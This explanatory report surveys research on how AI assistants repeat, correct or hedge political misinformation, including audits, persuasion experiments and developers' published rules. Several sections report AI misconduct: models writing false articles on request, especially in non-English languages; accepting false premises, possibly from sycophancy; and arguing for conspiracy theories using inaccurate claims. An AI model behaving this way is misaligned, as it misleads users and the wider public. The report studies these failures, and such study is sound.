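Most popular assistants can now search the web and base an answer on the pages they find, so the answer depends on which pages exist. Researchers call a subject a "data void" when reliable pages about it are scarce and a search returns mostly poor ones. Lawfare gives the example of a superyacht called "My Legacy", which fringe websites falsely said Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought with stolen aid. Few reputable outlets would have had reason to write about the yacht before the rumour, so a search for its name could easily return the false story.

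In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. A month later *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an independent audit, found that 21 of 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each place.

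Those 34 citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had corrupted the models generally, they should also have cited its sites when asked about its better-known claims. The researchers therefore blame data voids for most of the errors. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own audit was small, and they acknowledge they can't rule out other causes.

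A working paper by Morgan Wack, who also worked on the studies of fact-checkers' coverage and of Grok described earlier, similarly found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. Wack and other researchers have also measured the effect of fact-checks. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from known influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3% and left the matter unclear in 16%.

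The models rejected fabrications 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checker had debunked them, and 76% of the time otherwise. They sometimes used wording specific to the published corrections, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections in training. But fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. The claims they debunked may have had more news coverage or been easier to disprove, so the fact-checks themselves may account for only part of the 17-point gap.

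The language of the question matters for the same reason. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. Mistral's assistant said there was no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. When asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

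Blocking known propaganda sites won't remove every page that supports a propaganda narrative. *SWARM* (2026) collected 2,183 pages that four search engines returned for queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Checking the pages against a list of propaganda outlets missed most of those that supported a narrative, because some were on mainstream sites.

Assistants also rarely tell readers who is behind a source. In a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections, 48.2% of 168 answers cited a partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The audit counted citations rather than false answers, and a partisan site can report accurately.

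### Questions that assume the falsehood

In June 2026 Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a historic monastery in Ukraine's capital, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. NPR included the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" in its test of chatbots that summer. Giving a reason would mean accepting that Ukraine did it, so an assistant has to reject the premise to answer accurately. The wording may also steer a web search towards pages that blame Ukraine.

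All six chatbots in the test rejected the premise, but earlier models often failed to reject false ones. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested three models on political prompts with a falsehood built in. A GPT model rejected the falsehood 84% of the time, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model only 2%. The Mistral model went along with it more than 90% of the time. Models from the same period differed so much that no single rate can describe how assistants in general handle a loaded question.

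An assistant might accept a false premise because it lacks the facts, or because it has learned to agree with people. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. If people prefer answers that confirm what they already think, this training rewards assistants for agreeing with users who are wrong.

For political falsehoods, the evidence on this route is thin. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes closest. It compares direct political questions with loaded ones to test whether a model that has the correct information also challenges a false claim. It also considers whether models copy the human habit of avoiding embarrassment in conversation. But a model could learn that habit from dialogue in its training text. To test whether the rewards are responsible, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it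 is trained with them, both with users who state their beliefs and with users who don't.

### Drafted posts and public replies

An assistant can also help a false claim spread when a user supplies the claim and asks the assistant to write it up. It hardly matters whether the model would label the claim false, because a person will publish the text.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) measured how often models write false articles on request, using 3,520 responses from each model across several languages. They complied least often in English and for stories about the United States. A Llama model complied more than 97% of the time in Nepali, and GPT-4o's compliance rate in Urdu was often 100%. This is strong evidence that protections that work in English can fail in other languages, but the study did not measure how many people make such requests or whether anyone reads the articles.

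Published text of this kind can return to assistants through searches or later training. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fed generated text back to models under controlled conditions. Complete false claims became more common in the output, although the models endorsed them less openly. An answer can therefore repeat a false claim while hedging it with a phrase such as "some reports say".

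Grok's public replies on X are different because what people share there directly affects which questions Grok gets. A widely seen post will probably attract more requests to verify it. Many of those requests arrive while the story is new, when reliable pages about it may not exist yet.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran a trial in which it asked several chatbots about false claims then circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the chatbots said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving the wrong one.

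### NewsGuard's audits

The most widely reported figures on how often chatbots repeat falsehoods come from NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*. Analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online and put each one to a chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. For the false claim that Ukraine bombed a monastery, an "innocent" prompt might ask whether it did. A "leading" prompt would ask why Ukraine bombed it, and a "malign" prompt might ask for a news article blaming Ukraine. The analysts classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it adds a warning.

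NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's June report (2025) and its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give the results for those two months.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
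| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The debunking figures for the two Augusts are calculated by subtracting the other categories from the total. Over the year, non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline one.

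NewsGuard attributes the change to chatbots that now search the web and no longer decline to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that both changes also made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts. The explanation does not fit Perplexity well, since it always relied heavily on search. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rates in August 2025, at 10% (three of 30 answers) and about 17% (five of 30).

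The rate also rose by 15 points between July and August 2025. The chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, but the claims used to test them had changed. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats under all three prompts adds ten points to the overall rate. Comparing two audits a year apart has the same problem, so the near-doubling is weak evidence of a trend.

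Later results don't show the rise continuing. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at just over 28%. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) describes another test of 11 chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts by arguing that real users often arrive with assumptions and some want propaganda. That is reasonable, but a single average combines writing a false article on request with misinforming someone who asks a sincere question, and these are different failures. The July 2026 figures of 24% in English and 33% in Mandarin are more informative about ordinary users because Lin and Blachez left out the malign prompts.

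### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

In August 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, published a test it ran with NewsGuard. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, one worded neutrally and one worded as if the narrative were true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with AI summaries from the first three.

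Reviewers checked whether each AI answer began correctly, whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They classed an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and "muddled" if it met only some. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives.

In an NPR test, AI chatbots failed to challenge a foreign propaganda narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. The search engines' 62 AI summaries did worse than either, though they still debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Bing's failed more than half the time.

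The comparison with search is useful because people who don't ask a chatbot will often search the web instead. But the standard for search engines was more lenient. A results page failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false links and one accurate one passed, although a reader might have clicked on a false one. On the other hand, one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian, and some of the narratives were Russian, which may have raised the failure rate for search.

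Results depend partly on how muddled answers are scored. Asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count the answer as a debunk, but it wasn't a complete failure either.

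About a quarter of the answers in NPR's test did not debunk the claim, which is close to the 24% that Lin and Blachez found for similar questions in English. So the gap between NPR's 7% and NewsGuard's figures may come largely from how the two classify half-wrong answers.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and not typical of how people use its products. That is a fair caveat, since a 7% failure rate on foreign propaganda that an auditor selected does not imply that 7% of all political answers are false. The same caveat applies to NewsGuard's 35%. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest because it sells source ratings and data on false claims. NPR is a separate organisation, but it relied on NewsGuard's list of narratives and fact-checks.

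These audits also tested only false claims. An assistant that denied everything would get a perfect score, so the audits can't measure how well assistants tell true claims from false ones. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a Stanford-led study that avoids this problem by testing 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated anywhere from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The audits also use direct questions about each falsehood, so they would miss errors like most of those in the bushfire experiment, which appeared when nobody had asked about arson.

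### Whether assistants repeat viral claims more often

None of these studies tested whether assistants repeat false claims more often when those claims have spread further among people. NewsGuard chooses claims that are spreading, but it publishes only a single combined rate.

Indirect evidence is mixed on whether viral claims are more likely to mislead assistants. If many people write about a viral claim, its repetition in training text could make models more likely to accept it. But a viral claim is also more likely to attract fact-checkers and reporters, and models rejected fact-checked fabrications more often than unchecked ones. The chatbots that cited Pravda sites did so mainly on obscure subjects, which suggests that little-known claims may be more dangerous when an assistant can search the web. Timing could reconcile these results if a fast-spreading story is most likely to mislead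 an assistant in its first hours and least likely after corrections appear.

To test whether a story's popularity affects assistants' answers about it, researchers could take several hundred true and false stories with known numbers of reshares and ask assistants about each one within an hour of its appearance, a day later and a month later. They would also need to count the reliable pages available each time, to separate the effect of popularity itself from the effect of any extra reporting it may attract.

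## What correcting, hedging and refusing do to the people who read the answer

People may still believe a false claim after an assistant answers accurately, and a poorly worded answer may strengthen that belief. Researchers have studied this mostly in online experiments with paid participants, who talk to a model or read a reply it wrote. The evidence on the timing of corrections comes from the live feed on X, where volunteers write them.

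### Conversations that correct

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which an AI model argued against a conspiracy theory that the person talking to it believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large effects for a correction, and had barely risen again two months later.

To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 US adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model restated the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

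| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model writes about half as much | 13.8 |
| Model has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly less effective than the standard one. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half the standard version's effect, so tone or length could still matter somewhat.

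In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a control chat about an unrelated subject. A single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered belief by 11.8 points. After adjusting for the control group's change, Costello and colleagues estimated that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect. Asking an assistant one question and reading one answer is closer to receiving this message than to having a long debate.

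Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Among those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The participants also agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas outside a study a committed believer may never ask an assistant for the evidence.

Correcting one belief may not make people better at judging the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people over a month to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real. Help from an AI model raised their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. The sample was small, and each unassisted test had only four new items. The researchers had also removed the items the AI got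 wrong, so the 21% gain is close to a best case.

### When little is known yet

A model responding to a new rumour lacks the years of rebuttals it can draw on for old conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore tested conversations with a language model soon after two shootings. One experiment, with 472 US adults, took place 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The other, with 1,042, took place 6 to 8 days after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

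Compared with an unrelated chat, the conversations lowered belief in participants' own theories by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second. That is a little over half the effect in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. The conversations also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. The model's replies relied less on facts than they had with older theories, and more on calls for caution, questions and recommendations of credible sources. One argument in them was that gaps in the official account were not evidence of a cover-up. For Eric Tucker's tweet about the Austin buses, a similar answer on the first evening would have been that nobody had yet found out who hired the buses.

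The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. Two months later, after a second gunman was found on Trump's property, people who had taken part in the first debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan. Both experiments began at least three days after the event, and by then many viral posts have already done most of their spreading.

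### The same methods work for false claims

If facts persuade people, invented facts might too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Participants also rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and had similar effects on belief.

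Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points but left the fall at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. Some danger remained, because a selection of true facts can still mislead. Without the instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the ordinary GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points.

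Two other results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when models argued against it, but rose by at most about 9 points when models argued for it, and that rise could have been due to chance. People therefore seemed more cautious about passing on a claim than about believing it, although nobody published these posts.

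Persuasion is similarly linked to information when the topic is political. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

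The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to fabricate information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models persuade by supplying a lot of information, some of which is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this explanation. AI was more persuasive than human experts, but only as persuasive as them when the amount of information it could deliver was limited.

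Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, which means that the message had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. This is consistent with *Just the Facts*, which estimated the message's share at 79%, because 66% to 71% is within the range of uncertainty around that estimate.

### What a hedge tells the reader

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested an assistant's answers in an imitation of a social media feed. They showed 2,159 US adults 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw a fact-check by ChatGPT or by a person. ChatGPT was much better at recognising false headlines than true ones:

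| Headlines | ChatGPT judged true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

In one study, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve participants' discernment, the gap between their belief in true and false headlines. Human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points. The human fact-checks were always right and began with a clear verdict, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI.

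ChatGPT's replies did harm in two situations. When a reply called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points, as one would expect if people trusted the reply. When a reply expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9 points and willingness to share it rose by 10.

The wording of ChatGPT's uncertain replies may explain why they made false headlines more believable. They often said that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it. A reader who had been ready to dismiss the headline might have taken "possible" as mild support. Readers who had seen ChatGPT firmly reject many other headlines might also have taken the lack of a rejection as a sign that the headline was true. That would have been a sensible guess in this sample, since 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true.

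This result depends on only two false headlines and a model from early 2023, so the 9-point figure may not apply to current assistants. Later experiments suggest, more generally, that a hedge helps only when it is attached to answers that warrant it.

Needless hedging can weaken a good correction. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 US participants AI replies about factual claims and opinions, varying how confident the replies sounded. The replies about factual claims were always correct. Neutrally worded replies moved beliefs 15.6 points towards the AI's position, emphatic ones 13.2 points and hedged ones 10.6. People moved away from the AI's position about 23% of the time after a hedged reply, compared with about 18% after a neutral or emphatic one.

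*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hedging in a task unrelated to politics. When researchers hedged only wrong answers, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right answers barely changed. When researchers instead placed hedges using a measure of the model's uncertainty, they also hedged some right answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%.

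Models are not very good at choosing which answers to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), so a hedge gives readers some warning of an error, but they still can't rely much on an answer without one.

Where a caveat appears in an answer may matter too. Morgan Wack told NPR that a late caveat, like the one in Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, was better than none, but he doubted its value if readers had to scroll through "seven things repeating disinformation" to reach it. His concern is reasonable, but NPR did not measure what readers took from the answers.

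### Refusals and claims without a label

None of these experiments tracked what people did after an assistant refused to discuss a claim. Some people might drop the subject, while others might reword the question or try a search engine. In NPR's test, a search engine was more likely than a chatbot to leave a falsehood unchallenged.

The closest evidence comes from the fourth experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, in which Costello and colleagues asked four leading models of the time to argue for participants' theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, refused outright in 16% and argued against the theory in 63%. Among participants whom GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince, belief fell by 14 points on average. Belief can therefore drop substantially when a model declines to promote a falsehood, but most of these participants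 also received a correction, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of refusal alone.

Putting warnings on some false posts may also lead readers to assume that posts without warnings are accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that their study of X could not test for this effect.

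When fact-checkers label some false stories, readers have reason to trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more. If 20 out of 100 stories are false and fact-checkers label five of them, 15 of the remaining 95 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled story is true rises from 80% to 84%. If fact-checkers labelled 18 of the 20, it would rise to about 98%. Readers go wrong if they assume that fact-checkers have labelled nearly all the false stories when they have labelled only a few.

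Users of assistants could make the same mistake. Someone used to seeing an assistant correct false claims might take an answer without a correction or caveat as confirmation that a claim is true. The figures in *Wrong with Confidence* suggest that they would often be wrong, although the study did not measure users' reactions.

### Repeating a falsehood in order to correct it

People tend to find a statement more believable after they have seen it several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Rani and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that knowing the facts does not reliably protect people from this effect. A correction could therefore do some harm, because it has to repeat the claim.

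False claims can also keep influencing people's reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The research that Rani and colleagues review suggests that a correction works better when it replaces the false explanation with another one. For example, saying that Tableau hired the buses for its conference explains the photographs of them in the Austin rumour, which a denial alone would not do.

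The benefit of correcting a claim usually seems to outweigh the harm of repeating it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites research that found corrections seldom backfire and fact-checks influence even people who distrust fact-checkers. The conversations about conspiracy theories discussed the false claims at length, yet belief in them fell. In the 2024 experiments, belief was still lower two months later, by which time any harm from repetition could have appeared.

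However, the people in those conversations had named the theories themselves, so they already knew them. Someone who asks an assistant about a rumour has usually heard it too, so repeating it in the answer adds little exposure. If an assistant brings up a rumour that nobody asked about, some users will hear it for the first time, and these experiments do not show how they would react. Rani and colleagues also cite evidence that corrections can backfire when people are distracted. Distraction may be more common when people are scrolling through a feed than when they are waiting for an answer to their own question.

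### How much a late correction loses

Slaughter and colleagues measured how a correction affects a post that is already spreading. They tracked 40,078 posts on X from March to June 2023 for which volunteers had proposed a Community Note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers estimated what would have happened without the note by combining posts that had spread in a similar way until the note appeared but never displayed one themselves.

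In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than they would have without it. But over the posts' whole lifetimes, the notes reduced reposts by only 11.6%. If the 46.1% reduction held for all later reposts, only about a quarter of reposts were still to come when the average note appeared.

The final column of this table applies the same calculation to notes that appeared at different speeds:

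| Time until the note appeared | Fewer reposts afterwards | Fewer reposts overall | Reposts still to come (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

During the first two days, delay only slightly weakens a note's ability to discourage new reposts. Most of the loss comes from reposts made before the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues warn that speed may not explain all the differences between the rows, because posts that receive quick notes may differ in other ways. Among posts that received a note after more than 47 hours, views grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27% more, so a very late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped sharing.

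Notes also changed the shape of cascades. Cascades with notes had shorter chains and lower structural virality than cascades without notes that grew by the same amount. True and false cascades, by contrast, have much the same shape once matched on size. The effect of notes on shape suggests that they influence people who receive a post through a chain of reposts more than those who get it directly from its author, perhaps because followers share the author's views or feel more loyal to the author.

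These results show what people did in a feed, not what they believed. Some users may have still believed a disputed claim but stopped reposting it because they did not want to be seen sharing it.

An assistant can respond much faster than Community Notes. Grok usually answers a request on X within seconds, according to Wack and Warren. They also cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The low agreement suggests that many of these posts were hard to judge, and a fast correction could still be wrong.

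A chatbot's answer reaches fewer people than a Community Note, which X displays to everyone who sees the post. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites preliminary work that links the arrival of Grok and Perplexity on X to lower use of Community Notes. If people ask a chatbot instead of writing a note, they get an answer sooner, but later readers of the post may see no correction.

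## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

Grok answers questions about new rumours within seconds, so nobody reviews its replies before they appear. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how their assistants should handle contested claims, and several publish those decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. It revised the document three times between late October 2025 and the end of October 2026.

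### OpenAI's rules on facts and values

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates factual questions from moral ones. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should use reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

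Under these rules, an assistant should correct the claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election. It should present both sides of the debate over requiring voters to show photo identification, but answer the factual questions in that debate from evidence.

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Acceptance by experts would add little to "evidential support", but if OpenAI means acceptance by the public, a false story that convinced many people would get more space in the answer. The instruction to favour evidence should prevent this on plainly factual questions, but many political questions mix facts with values. People also share some stories they don't believe, so a story that spreads widely isn't necessarily widely accepted.

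The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user words the question. An assistant that followed this rule would have given the same facts in reply to the neutral and loaded questions in NPR's test. OpenAI gives the example of a user who begins, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" In the approved reply, the model acknowledges that some people believe this, gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up. OpenAI rejects a stiffer reply in which the model apologises and refuses to endorse the claim. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified its guidance on false or unsupported premises on 18 August 2026.

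OpenAI also discourages refusals. It argues that declining to discuss a polarising subject is a form of agenda because it favours the prevailing account.

### When to hedge

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a difficult question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This fits the experiments in which hedging a correct answer made it less persuasive. But the ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers without hedging, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

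Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 8, 0, −5 and −10 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, a confident answer would earn 6 points on average and a hedged one 5.4, so it should answer confidently. At 60%, a confident answer would earn 2 points on average and a hedged one 2.8, so it should hedge. The two options are equally good at about 71%. If a confident wrong answer scored −30 instead of −10, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but the model would need about a 93% chance of being right to justify a confident answer.

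OpenAI tells the model to consider the consequences of being wrong. It mainly describes consequences for the user, from embarrassment to physical harm, and asks for more caution when errors could do serious real-world damage. It doesn't discuss what happens if the user passes the error on, or if many other users receive it too.

### Political messages at scale

The October 2025 Spec forbids the model to help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. For example, the model may write a persuasive speech for an election candidate, but it may not write posts that exploit the economic anxieties of 18- to 25-year-olds in Britain to stir up anti-government feeling. No user or developer can override this rule.

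The rule restricts whom a message can target but doesn't require the message to be true. A post telling the general public that paid protesters had arrived in Austin by bus would not break it. A separate rule bars the model from misleading users or third parties, but explicit instructions can override it.

OpenAI deals with large-scale political messaging mostly through its Usage Policies, which bind customers and prohibit political campaigning, including mass-produced messages. The company also lists "scaled" manipulation among the uses it will never allow. These rules limit how many messages people can produce with the model, whereas the 2018 study measured how far a claim spread after people posted it.

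### The October 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops most of the detailed guidance on style and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

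OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. This differs little from the October 2025 version, in which only explicit instructions could override the default.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the list of uses OpenAI will never allow is unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That would be a serious weakness for contested claims, because almost any rule gives the right answer about whether the Earth is flat, but assessing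 a two-hour-old rumour requires judgement about limited evidence.

Other critics object to neutrality itself. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral in "morally wrong or offensive" situations* reported that, under an earlier update, ChatGPT would affirm both that "Black lives matter" and that "all lives matter", and argued that removing protections of this kind is a political stance. OpenAI concedes in the October 2025 text that its neutrality may be controversial, but says an assistant's purpose is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". That doesn't fully answer the objection, because deciding which questions deserve neutrality requires a moral judgement, as OpenAI's exception for slavery shows. But the objection concerns disputes over values, and isn't a reason to be neutral about facts.

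Models also may not follow the rules their developers write. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' published rules, reports that "significant gaps remain". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with the Spec.

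### Claude's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid lying and to match its confidence in a claim to the evidence and reasoning behind it, even if that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body.

On political subjects, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence is meant for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like the answer.

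Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with a very large number of people, so if it nudged them all towards its own views, it could affect society much more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to help people weigh evidence for themselves. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them.

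Claude weighs possible harms partly by how many people they would affect. A claim's popularity could therefore matter indirectly, since a wrong answer about a rumour that a million people ask about would mislead more people than one about an obscure rumour. But the constitution contains no instruction to treat a claim as less likely to be true, or to answer it differently, because it is spreading quickly.

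### Testing whether a model treats both sides alike

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of requests. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or evaluating evidence. The two requests in each pair address the same issue from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might ask for a case for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for a case for the Republican alternative.

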